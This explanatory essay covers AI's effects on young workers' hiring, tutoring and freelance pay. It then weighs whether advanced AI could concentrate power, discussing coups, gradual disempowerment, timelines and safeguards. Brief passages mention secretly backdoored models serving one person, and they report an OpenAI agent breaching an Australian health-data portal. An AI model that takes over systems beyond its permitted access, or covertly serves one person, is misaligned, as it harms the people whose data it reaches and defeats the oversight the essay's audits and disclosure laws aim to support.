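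The 28 per cent fall is in hiring, so it can't be compared directly with the American 19 per cent, which measures something else. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 young workers, and each year employers hire 200 and another 200 leave. If hires fall by 28 per cent and departures by 23 per cent, employers take on 144 people and 154 leave. The occupation ends the year with 990 young workers, a loss of only 1 per cent, even though there were 56 fewer openings for people looking for a first job.

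| | United States | France | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | One payroll company, to June 2026 | National records of hires and departures, to March 2026 | Register of the whole workforce, to June 2025 |
| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 22–25 |
| What the researchers counted | People in work | New permanent contracts | People in work at the same employer |
| Exposed jobs compared with others | 19% lower | Down 28%, against 7.5% | 6.5% lower |

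The width of the age band also affects how quickly slower hiring shows up. A worker who turns 26 drops out of the American count even if she keeps her job, so about a quarter of the group leaves each year and employers must replace them to keep the number steady. Slower hiring therefore reduces this count quickly, but takes longer to show up in a nine-year band and longer still in a firm's total staff.

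The Swedish estimate compares workers at the same employer, so the result can't be explained by exposed workers being in struggling companies. It is about a third of the American figure, but its data end a year earlier. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* quotes one of the researchers, who thinks generative AI was partly responsible but links the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

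In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. According to the news site Head Topics, employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy is the more obvious explanation for a decline in both kinds of job. OECD (2026) takes a similar view of rich countries generally, because young people's prospects began to worsen before chatbots were available.

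These findings can be reconciled. A weak job market can reduce hiring of all young people while AI reduces it further in some occupations, and the American and French comparisons are designed to measure only that further reduction. The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for the whole decline. None of the studies finds that large numbers of people already in work have lost their jobs to AI.

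Surveys of employers are less useful for showing who has gained from AI. Banque de France (2026) reports that euro-area firms that use AI more tend to expect faster employment growth in manufacturing and services, but this may be because growing firms have more money to spend on AI.

### Beginners and experts

Whether AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers seems to depend on the task. In a study published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents became slightly faster but their quality fell a little. The assistant's suggestions were based on what good agents had said in past conversations, so other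 agents could use similar replies.

Nicholas Otis and colleagues found the opposite in a trial that gave small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average it made no difference, but businesses that had been doing well improved and weaker ones did worse. A support agent can check at once whether a suggested reply fits the customer's question, but a shopkeeper who gets ten ideas for raising sales has to judge which of them suits her shop, and the stronger owners probably already had that judgement. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

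Results from 2026 trials of AI tutors are just as varied. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than pupils there usually gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, which widened the gap between them and weaker pupils. Google was testing its own product, but the trial was randomised and Google reported the uneven gains.

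*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy's lessons with an AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils seldom used the tutor, so the gains were small and similar to those from the lessons alone. Liu and colleagues found that sections of an American university course with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than the other sections. Perhaps students let the tutor do work they needed to practise. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, which may explain much of the difference in results, although the pupils, subjects and software also differed.

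The literate Vai got better at the tasks they used their script for, and students may likewise get better at whatever they use an AI tutor for. Students who have the tutor set problems practise mathematics, but those who ask it for answers get practice in asking questions rather than solving problems.

### Who keeps the time saved

A person can benefit greatly from AI and have no more bargaining power than before. Suppose a freelance translator charges $300 for a ten-hour job and does four a week. With AI, each job takes six hours. If her clients keep paying $300 and send her more work, she can earn $2,000 in a 40-hour week. But other translators have the same software, and one offers to do the job for $180. She has to match that price, and needs nearly seven jobs a week to earn the $1,200 she earned before. If she still gets only four, she works 24 hours for $720, and her clients save the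 other $480.

The clients may in turn keep the saving or pass it on. The French firms that Genre and Parpais surveyed expected larger productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right about both, little of the gain will reach their customers through lower prices. As with Babbage's pins, how much does will depend on how much competition the firms face.

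There is a similar problem with the customer-support agents. The best agents supplied the examples the assistant learned from, and beginners could then do more of what those agents did. The company needed the best agents' skill less than before, and it didn't have to pay them for their examples.

People who use AI outside work have fewer such worries. A tenant who uses it to understand her lease benefits, often for free, and no landlord or employer can easily take that understanding from her. Across a billion users, these benefits may be worth more than Nvidia's profits, but they don't appear in any company's accounts and are hard to measure. Users still have no say over how the model answers, which topics are off limits or what it will cost next year. They can switch to a rival app if they dislike the terms, which puts some pressure on the supplier as long as there are several good ones.

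A company with engineers can run an open-weight model itself, so that no supplier can raise the price or withdraw it. That option also depends on governments. The House committee chairs called American companies' use of Chinese models a security risk. They recommended barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models. If Congress imposed the bans without building up American open models, the affected companies would have fewer alternatives when they negotiated with the American laboratories.

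## Whether advanced AI would concentrate power more than earlier tools did

Governments and employers in 2026 still need most of the people who use AI. People who fear extreme power concentration, where a very small group holds largely unchecked power over everyone else, are mainly worried about systems that nobody has built yet. Rose Hadshar works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might change society. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that if AI never improved beyond the systems available at the time, she would expect power to become concentrated only to a degree familiar from history.

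### The case for concentration

The argument has four premises:

1. Earlier cognitive tools needed many people to run them and to act on the results.
2. Advanced AI could do that work itself.
3. Those in power would then need fewer workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
4. People whom nobody needs have little to bargain with, so power would pass to whoever controls the AI.

In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar argues that large projects depend on many people who can resign or refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever is in charge therefore has to persuade many others that the project is acceptable, but someone with a large enough AI workforce would not have to. Hadshar thinks the danger is greatest when a few people are gaining wealth and seizing offices while the public loses track of what is happening.

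*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could reduce people's influence over institutions without anyone planning it. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or going on strike, but also without trying, because states depend on their taxes and firms on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate methods, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI removes it, elections may continue but give people less and less influence. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the profits on lobbying for rules that help them replace more.

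In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that earlier automation may be a poor guide to the effects of AI. Industrial machines mostly replaced muscle, so displaced workers could move to jobs that needed thought. Carvalho warns that next time there may be "no more rungs left on the cognitive ladder". Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith, and had to live among them. Carvalho presents the AI scenario as a tail risk, unlikely but terrible if it happened.

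Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* is about a sudden seizure of power. Dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants, who sometimes refuse orders. AI systems that obeyed one leader would remove that obstacle during the coup and afterwards, when strikes would no longer stop the economy.

Another version of the argument, known as the intelligence curse, compares AI with oil. A government that relies on oil revenue gains little by educating its citizens, and the same might be true of a government that relied on taxes from AI companies.

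### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others know, and objects to treating AI as a new kind of worker. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. On this view, the conflict to watch is the old one between people who produce information and those who distribute it. Farrell and colleagues don't conclude that AI is harmless. They note that people had to work hard to establish the libel law, editing and peer review that made print less damaging.

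The article described models that only generate text and images, and denied that more computing power would turn them into agents. Both claims are out of date, since models now carry out long tasks as agents. The article's point about ownership still holds, because a distributor can underpay the people whose work it uses whether or not its product can act as an agent.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI will change society at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, expects the largest effects to take decades. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes this pace to the need to build a product, reorganise the work around it and satisfy regulators after a model gains a new ability. AT&T's long struggle to replace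 its telephone operators fits this description well. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with past technologies. This objection is fair, because people who expect a sudden change later also expect the first years to look ordinary.

According to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries gained the lead more by spreading new technologies widely through their economies than by making breakthroughs. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more from spreading machine tools through many industries, which took large numbers of ordinary engineers.

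If AI follows the same pattern, a government that kept its best models to itself would fall behind one that let millions of people use them. But Ding compares countries. Within a country, AI could spread through every industry while a few investors owned the suppliers. The pattern also depends on the first premise. Countries had to train engineers to install machine tools, but a sufficiently capable AI might need much less human help.

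### Scribes, farmers and forecasts

Earlier tools needed people to run them, but often only a few. A Sumerian palace needed far more farmers than scribes. The farmers could hurt the king by leaving, while a scribe who quarrelled with him had nowhere else to work. Later machines replaced some specialists, such as the clerks who sorted census returns by hand, but no cognitive tool replaced the farm workforce or the army. The argument that AI would concentrate power more than earlier tools did therefore extends a trend beyond the historical record, which contains no case of a ruler whose tools let him do without most of the population.

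Even if AI did all the office work in a country, the country's rulers would still depend on farmers, nurses, electricians and soldiers. Carvalho's worst case therefore also includes capable robots.

The idea that AI will be able to do nearly everything is a forecast, and such forecasts depend on how the question is worded. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the answers should have been much closer. The survey also predates the most recent systems.

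AI has already reduced the need for people in smaller ways. For example, Chinese security agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police. This is some evidence for the third premise, although those agencies still employ many officers and the Communist Party still relies on a huge organisation.

### Oil states, pensioners and the right to refuse

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its people less. They fit the wider association between external revenue and autocracy, but how well their citizens have fared varies greatly from state to state. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, names Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty, which describes Oman poorly. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who study welfare in oil states, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately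 poor around 1970 and later had resource income of slightly above $8,000 a person.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan paid for clinics and his subjects benefited greatly, but he gave them no say in government. Norway did better on both counts, probably because it was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. So a new source of revenue doesn't by itself determine how a government treats people. But if surveillance makes revolt hopeless, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, future rulers may lack the sultan's motive to share.

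Retired people are a more encouraging example. Governments in rich democracies don't need their labour, yet pensions are among the largest items in most of these countries' budgets. Retired people vote, and workers expect to retire. Conversely, Southern planters needed black workers and still took away their votes. So being needed is neither necessary nor sufficient for having power.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Votes and courts can protect people whose work has no value, provided that officials obey the courts and soldiers refuse unlawful orders. But AI might replace those officials and soldiers. A pensioner's vote would then matter only if the machines, or the people who direct them, act on the election result. This seems to be the real point of disagreement, and evidence about wages cannot settle it.

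Even then, concentration might not last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome also has to explain why every means of correcting it would fail.

### A tool that acts and copies itself

Someone had to choose what a press printed, and a tax ledger raised no money until an official used it. An AI agent can make a decision, carry it out and deal with the consequences. The people who ran earlier tools could also bargain. When Prony underpaid Louis Saget, who did calculations for him, Saget complained and got a pay rise. A company does not have to negotiate pay when it runs another copy of a model.

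The argument that advanced AI would concentrate power usually depends on the AI obeying its owner. If it does not, the owner has less power, but nobody else necessarily gains any.

Copying AI models turns money into labour faster than hiring people does. A billionaire who wants 10,000 more engineers now has to find them, train them and get them to work together, and raising more people takes decades. Hadshar expects AI to remove most of these limits, because an owner with enough chips can run more copies. Suppose a company can run a million copies of a model and a citizen can afford one. If the model becomes twice as useful, both are better off, but the company still has a million times as much help.

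Copying can also spread power, as it does with open-weight models, but the chips that run them are harder to share. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a 2025 estimate that three developers had 88 per cent of business use of AI models through direct software connections. London's Stationers also had a monopoly on printing, but it applied only in England.

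Carvalho explains how a supplier could use such a position. A firm that spends $10 million a year on its accounts department might switch to an AI service for $3 million and dismiss the staff. Rebuilding the department would cost more than $10 million a year, so a sole supplier could raise its price to nearly that amount. If a rival offered an equally good service for $3.5 million, the supplier could charge little more than that.

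If advanced models turn out to be cheap to build, this kind of power shrinks. Carvalho still expects some of it to pass to large platforms that sell AI applications, much as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the companies that supplied its equipment. He also argues that workers would lose leverage however many companies supplied AI. Competition between those companies might keep prices low for employers, but it would not make employers need their staff any more than they would with a single AI supplier.

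80,000 Hours gives printing as an example of automation that moved power from the Church towards city merchants. Evidence from confiscated monasteries suggests that princes gained more than merchants did, because princes already had officials and armies. Governments could similarly take much of what AI companies have created.

### How little time there might be

In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. All the authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50 per cent. The authors also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

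These forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If the estimate is right, faster research should produce better AI, which would speed up research further. But the evidence comes only from that laboratory, and the forecasters have to judge how long the acceleration will continue. Replacing AI researchers is also a long way from replacing a country's workforce, and neither would automatically give one group control of the state. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that even accounts of people gradually losing power assume uninterrupted technical progress.

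Speed matters because societies have usually needed years to respond to a new tool. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while people and institutions kept their usual pace. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at that rate. In 1970, Norway's metalworkers resolved to challenge their employers' computer systems, and the law giving workers a role in designing such systems passed in 1977. If technology had moved ten times as fast, seven years of new computers would have arrived in about eight months, long before the law.

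Slow adoption would give people more time, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But they accept that someone using AI for an attack does not have to wait for other organisations to adopt it. A laboratory that uses its own models for research also avoids many of the usual delays. Slow adoption by ordinary businesses is therefore a better reason to expect gradual job losses than to rule out a sudden advantage for a small group.

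### More suppliers and wider access

Most proposed safeguards would supply one of the conditions that limited the owners of earlier tools, the most familiar being competition. Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* recommends treating companies that rent out computing power like utilities. They would have to serve all customers on equal terms, let customers connect rival products and, if necessary, split off parts of their business. American states and Congress similarly regulated prices when railways controlled 90 per cent of coal transport. The Bell case suggests that the details matter, since free patents did little for rival telephone makers who had no one to sell to.

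Carvalho also regards competition policy as critical, but he expects governments to be tempted to favour a few national champions for fear of losing an AI race. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and essential parts of the chip industry spread across democratic countries, so that no single government controls them all.

Open access would give more people the tool itself. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best private ones, and they think any serious attempt to stop the spread would require licensing new models and restricting open weights. Such a system would create a powerful gatekeeper. They are already concerned by one example of government control, the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

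The strongest objection to open access is that dangerous abilities would spread along with useful ones. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software can help its staff fix them, or help a criminal, who can act without waiting for a committee's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risks. They propose making these systems more resilient to attacks from any source. They compare this with the early internet, when defenders caught up by improving browsers and fixing software faster, but only after serious damage.

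The comparison with earlier tools is less reassuring for biological weapons, because one failure could kill many people before anyone adapted. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put safeguards at those points.

Restricting access for a fixed period seems a reasonable compromise for software. Anthropic's two-month head start for selected organisations gave some defenders time to prepare without giving them exclusive access to the model for long. A fixed-period restriction is less convincing for an ability that would remain dangerous however much people prepared.

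### Ownership, audits and disclosure

If wages fall, people could receive income from owning part of the AI economy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests cooperatives and companies that give workers and other affected groups a stake. Norway's oil fund, worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen, is a national version of this idea. But income alone does not replace the leverage people have as workers, because a government can stop paying a dividend. Widely held voting shares that courts protect would be harder to take away.

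*Position* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Carvalho adds that income may become harder to tax. If a rich family uses its own robots to grow its food and make its clothes, there are no wages or sales for a tax office to record.

Audits and disclosure would give citizens and rival powers the information they need before they can object. Three American states have passed laws on the subject, which The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe.

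| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

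New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue, so the penalty alone may not deter a company that expects to gain from withholding information.

Prompt reporting would still be an improvement. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health-data portal in June 2026, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for some incidents of this kind and that the European duty to report also has key limitations.

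Forethought wants auditors to check whether anyone has trained a model to secretly serve a particular person. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its published safety framework could miss this. Even a thorough audit informs outsiders without giving them any power to decide, so its value depends on whether a court, legislature or customer can act on the findings.

### Limits on governments

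Earlier rulers had to win the cooperation of officials and officers. Some proposals would require such cooperation by law even where AI had made it unnecessary. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the American government to get Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk ways. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes that emergency systems have expiry dates and that independent boards be able to withdraw permission.

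These ideas address the weakest part of the case for optimism, which is that legal rights need someone to enforce them. But like older safeguards, they can be removed or suspended. A wartime act, for example, suspended the confidentiality of the American census. Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of its safeguards. It thinks that some are beyond any one person's power to remove, and that others would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and people had heard a convincing case for them.

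Safeguards meant to limit AI companies can also give presidents more power. A government that decides which models anyone may release gains the kind of control English monarchs had over printers, but theirs reached only one island. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore prefer ordinary legislation to emergency orders, although they concede that the federal government has been slow to legislate.

### When no group decides

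In every earlier case, power moved from one set of people to another. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this pattern, because decisions might pass to the systems themselves. A company whose managers check every AI recommendation may lose business to one whose managers do not. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that people will feel strong pressure to let AI decide if its decisions turn out better than theirs, and that competition could force even reluctant firms to follow. The owners would still hold their shares, but they might only be approving plans they no longer understood.

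AI leaders argued publicly in November 2026 about whether humans should hand decision-making power to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand such power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

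Anthropic replied that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car, whose passenger chooses the destination, but less clear for a finance ministry. One AI system might forecast revenue, another draft the budget and a third check it for errors, each completing a task. The minister would still have the legal authority to reject the budget, but might have no practical way to judge it except by asking another AI.
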